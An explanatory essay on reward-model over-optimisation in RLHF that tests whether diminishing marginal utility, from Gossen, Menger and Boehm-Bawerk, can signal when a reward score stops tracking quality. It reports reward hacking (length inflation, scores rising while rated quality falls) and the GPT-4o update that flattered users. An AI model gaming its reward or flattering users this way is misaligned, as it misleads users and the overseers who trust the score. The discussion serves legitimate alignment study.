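# Diminishing marginal utility as a warning sign of reward-model over-optimisation

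## Reward models, over-optimisation and the proposed warning sign

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer a score predicting how well people would judge it (many papers call this score the proxy reward). Developers build one by asking people which of two answers is better, over many pairs. They then train a language model to produce answers that score higher. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to turn raw text predictors into usable chat assistants.

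The method has a well-known failure called over-optimisation. The score is only an estimate of human judgement, and training can keep raising it after the answers have begun to get worse. This is hard to detect because the score developers monitor keeps improving.

One idea for detecting over-optimisation comes from economics. The law of diminishing marginal utility holds that the extra satisfaction from one more unit of a good, its marginal utility, shrinks as the units add up. A twentieth sweet, for example, adds much less than a third. If improvements in answers slow in the same way, the shape of the score's rise may show when the score no longer reflects quality. No published experiment seems to test the law by name for this purpose, so the evidence has to come from related work.

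### From comparisons to a score

Summarisation was one of the first tasks on which the method worked well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to read Reddit posts and pick the better of two summaries of each, gathering nearly 65,000 choices. The hired readers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful readers differ on about a quarter of the pairs.

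The team then took a language model that could already write summaries and added a small component that outputs a single number. They trained this model until the summaries people had picked tended to get the higher number.

The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

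$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, two points to 88%, and three to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ on the pairs in the data. The loss for a pair is about 3.05 if the model scores the rejected option three points higher, and about 0.05 if it scores the chosen option three points higher.

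Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that only differences between scores count, which matters when reading a score curve. Adding ten to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The score therefore has no natural zero, and developers choose one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

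### Two ways to raise the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which the developer samples n answers to the same question from a language model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model over repeated rounds. In each round, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

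Either way, the answers move away from what the starting model would have written. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With π for the optimised model and π₀ for the starting model, it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\right]$$

The KL divergence of the optimised model from the starting model can be estimated by having the optimised model write many answers, calculating how many times likelier each answer is under that model than under the starting one, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models behave identically and about 6.9 nats when the answers are typically a thousand times likelier under the optimised model.

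For best-of-n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives the KL divergence directly. Keeping the best of 16 answers gives 1.8 nats, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) goes as far as the best of 60,000, which gives 10.0 nats, about four more than the best of 1,000 for sixty times as many answers.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Any claim about a marginal gain, the improvement from one more unit of some input, therefore has to name the input, because one more training step, one more draw and one more nat of KL divergence are different things.

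During reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score. Stiennon and colleagues argued that this penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was good at scoring.

### When score and quality part

Length is a common example. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that average users tend to like longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy. Reward models learn this preference and exaggerate it. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits shortened a summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a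 correlation of 0.533 between length and score in a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that rewarding length alone reproduces most of the improvement that RLHF brings in chat.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, against a reward model. They tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares answers, with a correction for length. After training, the average answer had grown from 737 to 1,993 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the win rate had fallen from 40.1% to 33.9%.

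That case is less clear than it looks. The same model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on a second benchmark, which the team ran without a correction for length. The larger Qwen3-8B more than doubled the length of its AlpacaEval answers and still gained about three points after the correction. All the judges were language models, so we don't know how people would have judged the answers. The better evidence that the extra words added nothing useful comes from the team's remedy, which scales the reward down as answers get longer. With it, Qwen3-4B reached a win rate of 44.1% at 859 tokens.

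Over-optimisation is the stage at which raising the score further lowers rated quality. Rated quality is how good people judge the answers to be, whether they give ratings or choose between each answer and one from a fixed set. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores highly on new questions too, because the fault lies in what the score measures. Checking the score on held-back questions, the standard guard against overfitting, will therefore not reveal over-optimisation.

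Stiennon and colleagues found, using human judges, that light optimisation improved the summaries but heavy optimisation made them worse, until higher scores went with summaries people liked less. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in models trained against written grading criteria, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern across training methods and model sizes.

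An inaccurate score does not always lead to over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This score still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n will keep picking good ones however large n gets. The harmful errors are those that favour the answers optimisation selects.

Tracing the turn in detail with human judges is expensive because every point on the curve needs a large batch of new judgements. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in place of the judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and graded the results with the large one,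 called the gold reward model. No language model in the experiment trains against the gold model, and it can grade any number of answers cheaply. But it is itself only a model of human judgement, so the curves show one reward model's scores diverging from another's, and people's judgements might diverge from the score at a different point.

### Three claims about the score curve

A real training run usually has neither a gold reward model nor a steady supply of human judges. Human feedback is too expensive to collect during training, which generates a large number of answers (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). As a result, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers usually watch the score and the KL divergence, and they often leave out a separate check of quality or run it only at the end.

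OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that agreed with almost anything a user said. It withdrew the update three days later. By Lambert's account, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal outweighed the main rewards during training. Offline tests looked good, and users in a trial preferred the new version. Expert testers said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery.

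A warning sign that anyone could read from the score alone would be very useful here. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, however, even the score and KL curves together show no sign of the decline. The first two claims below contradict this.

1. The flattening sign: when each further stretch of training adds less to the score than the stretch before, over-optimisation is close or has begun.
2. The steady-rise sign: when the gains in score fail to shrink, the score has left quality behind.
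3. The gain ratio falls before quality does. This ratio is the gain in rated quality divided by the gain in score over the same stretch of training.

The flattening sign and the steady-rise sign both need only the score, which every training run already records, but they lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the score rises by 1.0, then 0.5, then 0.25 over three equal stretches of training. A developer who trusts the flattening sign would consider stopping, while one who trusts the steady-rise sign would see no reason to stop. If the score instead rose by 0.6 each time, the first developer would continue and the second would consider stopping.

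Calculating the gain ratio requires human ratings collected at several points during training, or a gold reward model if the experiment has one. Suppose the score rises by one point three times in a row, while the win rate rises by ten percentage points, then rises by four, then falls by one. The ratios are 10, 4 and −1. The drop from 10 to 4 is the proposed warning sign, and it appears while the answers are still improving.

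The reasoning behind the signs comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Quality has diminishing returns. Each further unit of optimisation improves the answers less than the unit before.
2. An accurate score inherits those diminishing returns, because it follows quality.
3. So the shape of the score curve tells whether the score is still accurate.

The first premise applies the law of diminishing marginal utility to machine-written answers. In 1871, the economist Carl Menger based this law on the order in which people put a good to its various uses.

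The steady-rise sign follows most directly. If improvement in quality must slow, and an accurate score must slow with it, then a score that keeps rising steadily is no longer accurate. The flattening sign needs a further assumption, because on these premises an accurate reward model would also produce a slowing score. It assumes that once the real improvements are nearly used up, any further score gains come mostly from the reward model's mistakes. A score that moved in strict proportion to quality would keep the gain ratio constant, even as both slowed, so a falling ratio means that the score is rising faster than the quality it is meant to measure.

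The first premise may fail when things are complementary, meaning that having more of one raises the value of the other. Gains can then grow. A few antibiotic tablets, for example, may be worse than none because they leave the more resistant bacteria alive, while the full course cures the infection. Some answers may work the same way. The steps of a proof are worth little until the last gap is closed. If training improves answers like that, quality can rise faster as training continues. An accurate score will then rise faster too, and the steady-rise sign will give a false alarm.

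## The law of diminishing marginal utility and its exception

The first premise is that each further unit does less good than the one before. The German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen set this out in 1854, and economists now call it Gossen's first law, or the law of diminishing marginal utility.

Write U(n) for the total benefit, or utility, that a person gets from n units of a good. The marginal utility of the nth unit is U(n) − U(n − 1), and under the law this difference shrinks as n grows:

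$$U(n+1) - U(n) < U(n) - U(n-1)$$

For a good that comes in continuous amounts, such as water, the same condition is a negative second derivative, $U''(x) < 0$. The curve of utility against quantity keeps rising but gets less steep. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall stated the law this way, with the benefit growing with the stock but at a diminishing rate.

Marshall thought nobody could measure satisfaction directly, so he measured it indirectly by the most a person would pay for the last unit. In his hypothetical example, a tea drinker buys six pounds a year if tea costs 50 pence a pound, ten at 24 pence and thirteen at 17. The tenth pound is therefore worth 24 pence to this buyer and the thirteenth only 17.

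One reason for the decline is satiety. The Austrian economist Eugen von Boehm-Bawerk gave the example of a long dinner, where appetite is much weaker by the fourth or fifth course than at the first, and too many courses end in disgust. But repeated enjoyment weakens only "beyond a certain point", as he wrote in *The Positive Theory of Capital*, so satiety alone does not rule out gains that grow at first.

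### Ranking the uses

The Austrian School of economists, which began with Carl Menger, had another argument, which doesn't depend on appetite. Most goods have several uses, some more important than others. A person with very little of a good will put it to the most important use. Once that use is satisfied, any extra goes to the next most important one. Menger concluded in *Principles of Economics* (1871) that a person who loses any one portion of a stock gives up only the least important of the satisfactions the stock provided.

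Boehm-Bawerk illustrated this with a hunter lost in the mountains, who has two identical bread rolls, one for himself and one for his dog. Each roll, even his own, is worth only the dog's meal, because if he loses either one, he will eat the other and the dog will go hungry.

Boehm-Bawerk's longer example is a farmer in a remote forest who must live for a year on the five sacks of grain he has harvested. Boehm-Bawerk scored the importance of each use of the grain out of ten, and the totals below are sums of his scores.

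| Sacks held | Use the last sack serves | Importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staying alive until the next harvest | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Eating enough to stay strong and healthy | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | Feeding poultry for meat | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | Making spirits | 4 | 28 |
| 5 | Feeding parrots for amusement | 1 | 29 |

If the farmer loses any one of his five sacks, he will give up the parrots rather than starve, so each sack is worth 1 to him. If he has only three sacks, each is worth 6, and a lone sack is worth 10 because his life depends on it. A sixth sack would be worth nothing to him unless he thought of another use for it.

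The same reasoning explains why bread is cheap and diamonds are expensive, which had puzzled earlier economists. Food as a whole matters far more than jewellery, but nobody chooses between all food and all jewellery. A loaf is worth whatever a person would go without if that loaf disappeared, which is very little in ordinary times. In a besieged town it can be a great deal, so the price of bread rises.

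The general argument is short. List the uses in order of importance, with values $v_1 \geq v_2 \geq v_3$ and so on. With n units, the owner serves the first n uses, so

$$U(n) = v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n \quad \text{and} \quad U(n) - U(n-1) = v_n$$

Each gain is the next value on a list that runs downwards, so gains can never rise. (They stay level where two uses matter equally.) This is little more than arithmetic, but it rests on four assumptions:

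1. Any unit can serve any use.
2. Each use takes exactly one unit.
3. The owner serves the most important uses first.
4. The value of one use does not depend on which other uses are served.

### Uses that help one another

The fourth assumption justifies adding the values together. The farmer might have two more uses for his grain. He could feed one sack to an ox, which could haul logs, and scatter another as seed on rough ground. Each use is worth 2 by itself. But a fed ox can also plough, and seed grows much better in ploughed soil, so the two uses together are worth 9.

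His first four sacks go where they went before, and bring gains of 10, 8, 6 and 4. With a fifth sack, his best plan is to stop making spirits and put two sacks into the ox and the seed. This raises his total from 28 to 33, a gain of 5, which is more than the fourth sack brought. A sixth sack lets him make spirits again, for a gain of 4, and a seventh feeds the parrots.

The farmer still chooses the best available plan at every step, but the gains rise because one use has made another more valuable. Economists usually say that the ranking of uses yields diminishing marginal utility so long as the uses do not complement one another. The economist J. Huston McCulloch treated this condition in a 1977 paper on the Austrian theory of the marginal use.

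Complementarity can also make gains rise from the start. For example, a foreman who buys identical two-way radios for a crew may care about how many pairs of workers can talk to each other. One radio connects nobody, two connect one pair, three connect three pairs and four connect six, so the successive gains are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each radio goes to a different worker, which is a separate use of the good, and each use makes the others worth more.

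### Thresholds

Gains can also rise when a single use takes several units, which breaks the second assumption. In Marshall's example, a room needs twelve pieces of wallpaper, and ten are worth less than ten-twelfths as much as twelve because they leave part of a wall bare. He added that a very short holiday may not refresh anyone, so one twice as long could do more than twice as much good. Marshall made these points in a footnote and considered them of little practical importance.

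A want that is satisfied completely or not at all is not in itself an exception to the law of diminishing marginal utility. In Boehm-Bawerk's example, one kitchen range meets the whole need and a second is useless, so marginal utility falls after the first unit, as the law requires. An exception arises only when it takes several units to satisfy the want.

The course of antibiotics has a threshold, with a penalty for falling short. If the infection needs fourteen tablets, the first thirteen together bring no benefit, and the fourteenth brings the cure. A patient who judged the treatment by its benefit so far would stop before taking the fourteenth. Once the infection is cured, further tablets bring no benefit and may do harm.

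Some economists deny that thresholds break the law. Murray Rothbard, a later member of the Austrian School, considered someone who has three eggs and needs a fourth to bake a cake. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three eggs are worth 5, 4 and 3 when boiled, and the cake is worth 20. The total value is 12 with three eggs and 20 with four, so each successive egg adds 5, 4, 3 and 8.

Rothbard replied in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that a single egg is the wrong unit here. The law applies only to units that are interchangeable, meaning equally serviceable, and the fourth egg makes possible a use that the first did not.

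Redefining the unit works well for wallpaper. If the unit is enough paper for one room, the owner will paper the living room first and the spare bedroom last, and the gains shrink again. It doesn't work for the foreman's radios. If the unit is two radios, the first unit connects one pair of workers, the second connects five more pairs, and the third connects nine more. Larger units make the increases steeper. Rothbard could still say that radios have no proper unit and so fall outside the law, but then the law holds because he has excluded the cases in which it would fail.

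That is a serious weakness in a warning sign, though it may be acceptable in a theory of value. Anyone who wants to predict a curve has to choose the unit before seeing the curve. A developer who plots a score against training steps has already chosen the step as the unit, and there is no guarantee that each step is equally useful.

### Two goods that complement each other

The units so far have all been of one good, but complementarity more often means a relation between different goods, such as needle and thread. Boehm-Bawerk gave the example of a pair of gloves that cost five shillings. If the owner loses one glove, he loses the whole five shillings, because the other is worthless alone.

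He thought such extreme cases were fairly rare, and that the parts of a set usually have some value by themselves. His example is three goods worth 10, 20 and 30 separately and 100 together. Without the first good, the other two are worth 50, so the first is worth 50 to someone who has the other two and 10 to someone who has neither. A collector who acquires the goods in the order listed gains 10, then 20, then 70. In the reverse order the gains are 30, 20 and 50, so they seem to be steadily declining until the collector acquires the last good.

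The effect is weaker when the missing piece is easy to replace. A builder who loses a few cartloads of bricks doesn't lose the value of the house, because the builder can buy more.

Boehm-Bawerk saw no conflict between these cases and the law. The collector never gets a second unit of anything, so the gains of 10, 20 and 70 are not the marginal utilities of successive units of one good.

Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, a British economist of the same period, gave complementarity between goods a precise form. Two goods are complements in Edgeworth's sense if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. For a utility function U(x, y), that means a positive cross-derivative:

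$$\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial x\,\partial y} > 0$$

Diminishing marginal utility is a condition on different derivatives, $\partial^2 U/\partial x^2$ and $\partial^2 U/\partial y^2$, which must both be negative. A function can easily meet both conditions. One that does is

$$U(x, y) = x^{0.6} \, y^{0.6}$$

When y stays at 1 and x rises from 0 to 4, each step adds less utility than the last. But when x and y rise together, utility is $t^{1.2}$, where t is the amount of each, so each step adds more than the last.

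| Step | Gain from raising x alone, with y = 1 | Gain from raising x and y together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.52 | 1.30 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.42 | 1.44 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.36 | 1.54 |

Both columns come from the same function. The law holds for x or y when the other is held fixed. It fails when both increase together because each increase in y also makes every unit of x more useful. At y = 4, a given increase in x brings 2.3 times the gain it brings at y = 1.

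Being complements is not enough to make joint gains rise, however. When both amounts increase at the same rate, the curvature of the total is

$$\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial x^2} + 2\,\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial x\,\partial y} + \frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial y^2}$$

The two outer terms are negative and pull the gains down, and the middle one pushes them up. With exponents of 0.6, the three terms are −0.24, +0.72 and −0.24, each multiplied by $t^{-0.8}$, so the middle term wins. With exponents of 0.4, the goods are still complements, but raising both together gives gains of 1, 0.74, 0.67 and 0.62. For functions of this form, joint gains rise only when the two exponents add up to more than 1. (All of this takes the scale of utility as given, and ordinalist economists object that a different scale can bend the same curve the other way.)

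When a single input raises both goods, growing gains in total utility don't show that either good is an exception to the law. Suppose that training improves both the accuracy of an answer (x) and its clarity (y). Accuracy is worth more in an answer that readers can follow, so the answers could improve faster and faster even if each quality has diminishing returns on its own.

### What the law covers

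Marshall attached an easily missed condition to the law, which is that the person's tastes have no time to change. Someone who hears a lot of good music may come to enjoy it more, but Marshall did not count this as an exception, since "the man is not the same at the beginning as at the end". The law compares larger and smaller stocks of a good for one person with fixed tastes, so it doesn't cover how a listener's satisfaction develops over months.

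The law also gives no way to compare utility between people. Marshall noted that two buyers who pay the same price for a ride may get quite different benefits from it, because the same money matters more to the poorer one. Ratings of a model's answers usually come from many people, so a change in the average rating can reflect a change in who is rating.

The law also doesn't determine where gains end. Boehm-Bawerk observed that enjoyment can turn into discomfort, but the point at which this happens can't be inferred from how much the gains have slowed. In his example, the gains fall from 10 to 4 over the first four sacks, yet the farmer is still better off with five sacks than with four. Even if the law applied to answers without exception, slower improvement would not by itself show that the answers will get worse.

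Training effort, finally, differs in kind from a stock of grain. The people who rate answers don't own or consume training steps, which are an input to making the answers, like labour on a field. Economists have a separate law for such inputs. Marshall distinguished the law of diminishing utility from the law of diminishing return from land, which concerns how much more a field produces when a farmer spends more on it. The law of diminishing return has its own exception. Further spending can bring a more than proportionate return if the field has had far less work than it needs.

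The Austrian derivation doesn't carry over to training steps either. It requires interchangeable units, but each training step acts on a model that earlier steps have changed. It also requires an owner who serves the most important uses first, whereas a training algorithm has no ranking of what matters to readers. It makes whatever changes raise the score, so it may well learn an easy, trivial improvement before a hard, important one. Quality may still improve more slowly as training goes on, but Gossen's law gives no reason to assume that it will.

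## How the choice of scale decides whether gains shrink

The second premise behind the warning signs is that an accurate score shows the same diminishing returns as quality. Whether a curve shows diminishing returns depends on the scales of its two axes, because changing either scale can straighten the curve or bend it the other way.

### The ordinalist objection

Economists encountered the problem of the vertical scale early in the twentieth century, when the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that people's choices show which of two options they prefer, but not by how much.

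Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, worked out the consequences of treating utility as only a ranking. Suppose someone ranks five situations from worst to best. An economist can number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so that every step up adds 1, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, so that the gains grow from 3 to 9. The gains shrink if the economist instead uses the square roots of the first series, which are 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and 2.24. Nothing the person chooses could show that any of these series is wrong. For ordinalists, the economists who accept only the ranking, the law of diminishing marginal utility therefore has no content, because renumbering can make it true or false.

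Edgeworth's complementarity has the same weakness. If a person's utility is $xy$, the cross-derivative is 1, so the two goods are complements. The logarithm of $xy$ ranks every combination of the goods in the same order, but it equals $\ln x + \ln y$, whose cross-derivative is zero. The function $-1/(xy)$ also keeps the order, and its cross-derivative is negative, which would make the goods rivals. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, gave the general formula. If φ is one utility function and F is any increasing function, then

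$$\frac{\partial^2 F(\varphi)}{\partial x\,\partial y} = F'(\varphi)\,\frac{\partial^2 \varphi}{\partial x\,\partial y} + F''(\varphi)\,\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial y}$$

The second term can have either sign, depending on how F curves, and it can outweigh the first.

A change of scale can therefore remove the exception to the law as well as the law itself. With the utility function $x^{0.6}y^{0.6}$, raising both goods together brought growing gains. If we take the logarithm of that utility, the gains shrink instead, to 0.83, 0.49 and 0.35 as both goods rise from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4.

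Hicks and Allen replaced diminishing marginal utility with a condition on trade-offs. As a person gives up more of one good, it takes ever larger amounts of another to make up for each unit lost. This condition depends only on how the person ranks bundles of goods, so renumbering the utility scale without changing the ranking doesn't affect it. But the condition is of no use for interpreting a score curve during training, because it compares equally good bundles and the curve tracks answers that are supposed to be getting better.

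McCulloch (1977), in *The Austrian Theory of the Marginal Use and of Ordinal Marginal Utility*, argued that the law of diminishing marginal utility need not be abandoned, because Menger's version rests on a ranking of uses and involves no arithmetic. In McCulloch's example, a good has four possible uses, which makes sixteen possible sets of uses, ranked from 0 to 15. Successive units of the good go to uses ranked 5, 3, 2 and 1. Squaring every rank gives 25, 9, 4 and 1, which still decline.

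This defence doesn't extend to score curves. In the same example, the totals for one to four units have ranks 5, 11, 14 and 15. Subtracting each total from the next, starting from zero, gives gains of 5, 6, 3 and 1, which rise before they fall. McCulloch avoids this problem by defining marginal utility as the rank of the extra use instead of the difference between two totals, but a developer looking for flattening has only the totals and has to subtract.

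Over-optimisation itself depends less on the choice of scale, because it means that quality falls, and renumbering cannot make a worse answer better. But the point at which average quality peaks can still depend on the scale. Suppose every answer from one model has a quality of 5, while half the answers from another have 0 and half have 9. The first model has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If the developer squares the qualities, the second model leads by 40.5 to 25. A win rate avoids this problem because judges only have to say which answer in each pair is better.

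### What a difference in score means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, reward scores show how strongly people tend to prefer one answer to another, as well as which one they prefer. The difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first, so a lead of one point always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. If a developer squared all the scores, the order could stay the same, but the predicted probabilities would be wrong.

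Economists had already seen that inconsistent choices could provide a scale in this way. People who face the same pair of options repeatedly don't always choose the same one. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, looked for a utility function u that satisfies

$$P(a \text{ over } b) \ge P(c \text{ over } d) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d)$$

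If the options are finely graded and the probabilities meet a consistency condition, such a function exists, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. Changing either one cannot turn shrinking gains into growing ones, so on this scale it is meaningful again to say that marginal utility diminishes.

However, the scale measures how reliably people choose one option over another, which may differ from how much better they think it is. Davidson and Marschak noted that their definition would make the gain in utility from five cents to six equal to the gain from nothing to a large sum, because people always choose the larger amount in both cases. They called this "intuitively absurd", so they restricted the theory to options between which people sometimes waver.

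Answers from a language model can raise the same difficulty in a milder form. Suppose that when an obvious spelling mistake is corrected, people prefer the corrected answer 99% of the time, because everyone notices the mistake and nothing else has changed. When a subtle reasoning error is corrected, they prefer the corrected answer 60% of the time, because most readers miss the error. An accurate Bradley–Terry model would add 4.6 points for the spelling and 0.4 for the reasoning. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that Bradley–Terry training captures which answer people prefer but not how strongly.

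Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that each question has its own arbitrary zero point, since people only compare answers to the same question. These zeros cancel out of the change in the average score if a developer tests each version of the language model on the same questions. But if each point on the curve comes from a fresh batch of questions, the average can move because the questions have changed.

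### Equal score gains, unequal win-rate gains

A developer can remove the arbitrary zero by choosing a reference answer for each question and measuring a new answer's lead, which is how far its score is above the reference answer's score. The table shows what each lead means if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

| Lead over the reference | Odds of winning | Win rate | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
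| 0 | 1.0 to 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 54.6 to 1 | 98% | 3 points |

All three columns describe the same improvement, but the score rises by the same amount each time, the win rate by less and less, and the odds by more and more. Gains in win rate must eventually shrink because it cannot exceed 100%, whereas a score in log-odds has no upper limit.

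The choice of reference answers also affects whether gains shrink. Suppose training produces four versions of a model, each one point ahead of the one before. Against answers as good as the first version's, the win rates are 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, so the gains shrink. Against answers as good as the fourth version's, they are 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, so the gains grow. A developer could therefore get shrinking or growing gains from the same training run by choosing a weaker or stronger reference.

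The choice of scale creates a serious problem for treating a steady rise in the reward-model score as a sign of over-optimisation. If developers measure quality by win rate, quality can have diminishing returns while a perfectly accurate score rises at a constant rate, because the score measures the same quality on a different scale.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing an answer that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two. But their scores differ by 2.3 points, as much as the scores of answers that win 50% and 91% of the time. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on the raw score would multiply the better answer's probability relative to the other's by about ten. In their view, Bradley–Terry scores are not automatically utilities, so they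 pass the score through a log-sigmoid function before training.

The gain ratio can also give a false alarm here. Dividing each gain in win rate by the one-point gain in score gives 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points per point of score. The ratio falls by almost nine-tenths even though the reward model makes no mistakes. To avoid this, a developer can convert each win rate w back into log-odds, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. The ratio then stays at 1 for an accurate score.

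Each question's win rate has to be converted to points before averaging over questions. If a model leads by four points on half the questions and has no lead on the rest, its average lead is two points. But its overall win rate is 74%, which converts to a lead of only about one point. Converting question by question requires several judgements of each question, so the ratio takes more work to measure.

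### Why the best attainable score flattens

The horizontal scale matters just as much. Researchers usually compare training methods by plotting expected score or win rate against KL divergence, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) notes. On that axis, the best attainable score has diminishing returns no matter what the score measures.

Treat the KL divergence as a budget. For each budget ε, let R(ε) be the highest expected score that any model can reach without moving further than ε from the starting model:

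$$R(\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\varepsilon$$

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls a model that reaches this maximum the optimal aligned model. By definition, no method can beat it at the same KL divergence. The curve of R against ε is the frontier.

The frontier is concave, meaning that equal increases in the budget never bring growing gains. The proof takes four steps.

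1. Take two budgets, ε₁ and ε₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best models for each. (If several models tie, any will do.)
2. Build a mixture that uses π₁ with probability t and π₂ otherwise, choosing afresh for each answer. Its expected score is exactly $tR(\varepsilon_1) + (1-t)R(\varepsilon_2)$.
3. The KL divergence of the mixture is at most $t\varepsilon_1 + (1-t)\varepsilon_2$, because KL divergence is convex. An answer with probability p under the new model and p₀ under the starting one contributes $p\log(p/p_0)$. The second derivative of that term with respect to p is 1/p, which is positive, so the term at an average of two probabilities is never more than the average of the two terms.
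4. The mixture therefore fits within the averaged budget. The best model for that budget must score at least as well, so

$$R\big(t\varepsilon_1+(1-t)\varepsilon_2\big)\ \ge\ tR(\varepsilon_1)+(1-t)R(\varepsilon_2)$$

This inequality is the definition of a concave function. The proof assumes that R is finite, which is true whenever scores have an upper limit.

A small example shows where the curvature comes from. Suppose the starting model gives an answer that scores 1 in 10% of cases and one that scores 0 in the rest. Leaving the model unchanged uses no budget, and always giving the high-scoring answer uses 2.30 nats. Tossing a fair coin to choose between these two policies gives the high-scoring answer 55% of the time. That mixture is only 0.63 nats from the starting model, which is less than the 1.15-nat average of the two budgets. A model that uses all 1.15 nats can give the high-scoring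 answer 74% of the time. The first half of the full budget therefore adds 64 percentage points, and the second half adds 26.

The models on the frontier have a known form. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives it as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_0}\left[e^{r(y')/\lambda}\right]}$$

λ is the weight of the KL penalty. A smaller λ makes the model favour high scores more strongly and moves it further from the starting model. With ideal training, λ is also the slope of the frontier at the final model, so one more nat would add about λ to the score. If a developer sets λ to 0.1 and trains perfectly, the gains will have shrunk to 0.1 points per nat by the end. The developer chose that figure before training, so it gives no information about the quality of the answers.

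### The same score curve with good and bad answers

The proof does not refer to quality, so it would hold even for a score that counted commas. An invented example with three kinds of answer shows how far score and quality can diverge on the frontier.

Ordinary answers make up 90% of the starting model's output and score 0. Good answers make up 9.9% and score 1. Both scores equal the answers' true quality. Rare answers make up the remaining 0.1% and score 2, but their true quality is −1. The figures below come from the formula for models on the frontier.

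| KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.53 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 1.72 | −0.46 |

The gains in score shrink from 0.62 for the first nat to 0.19 for the fifth. Quality peaks shortly after the first nat and then falls below its starting level. Flattening may seem to work as a warning sign here, since the gains in score drop by about half at roughly the point where quality starts to fall.

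If the rare answers are instead excellent, with a true quality of 2, the average scores stay the same, because they depend only on the scores and the starting probabilities. True quality now equals the score, so it rises all the way. A developer who stopped at the slowdown would lose more than half of the possible improvement.

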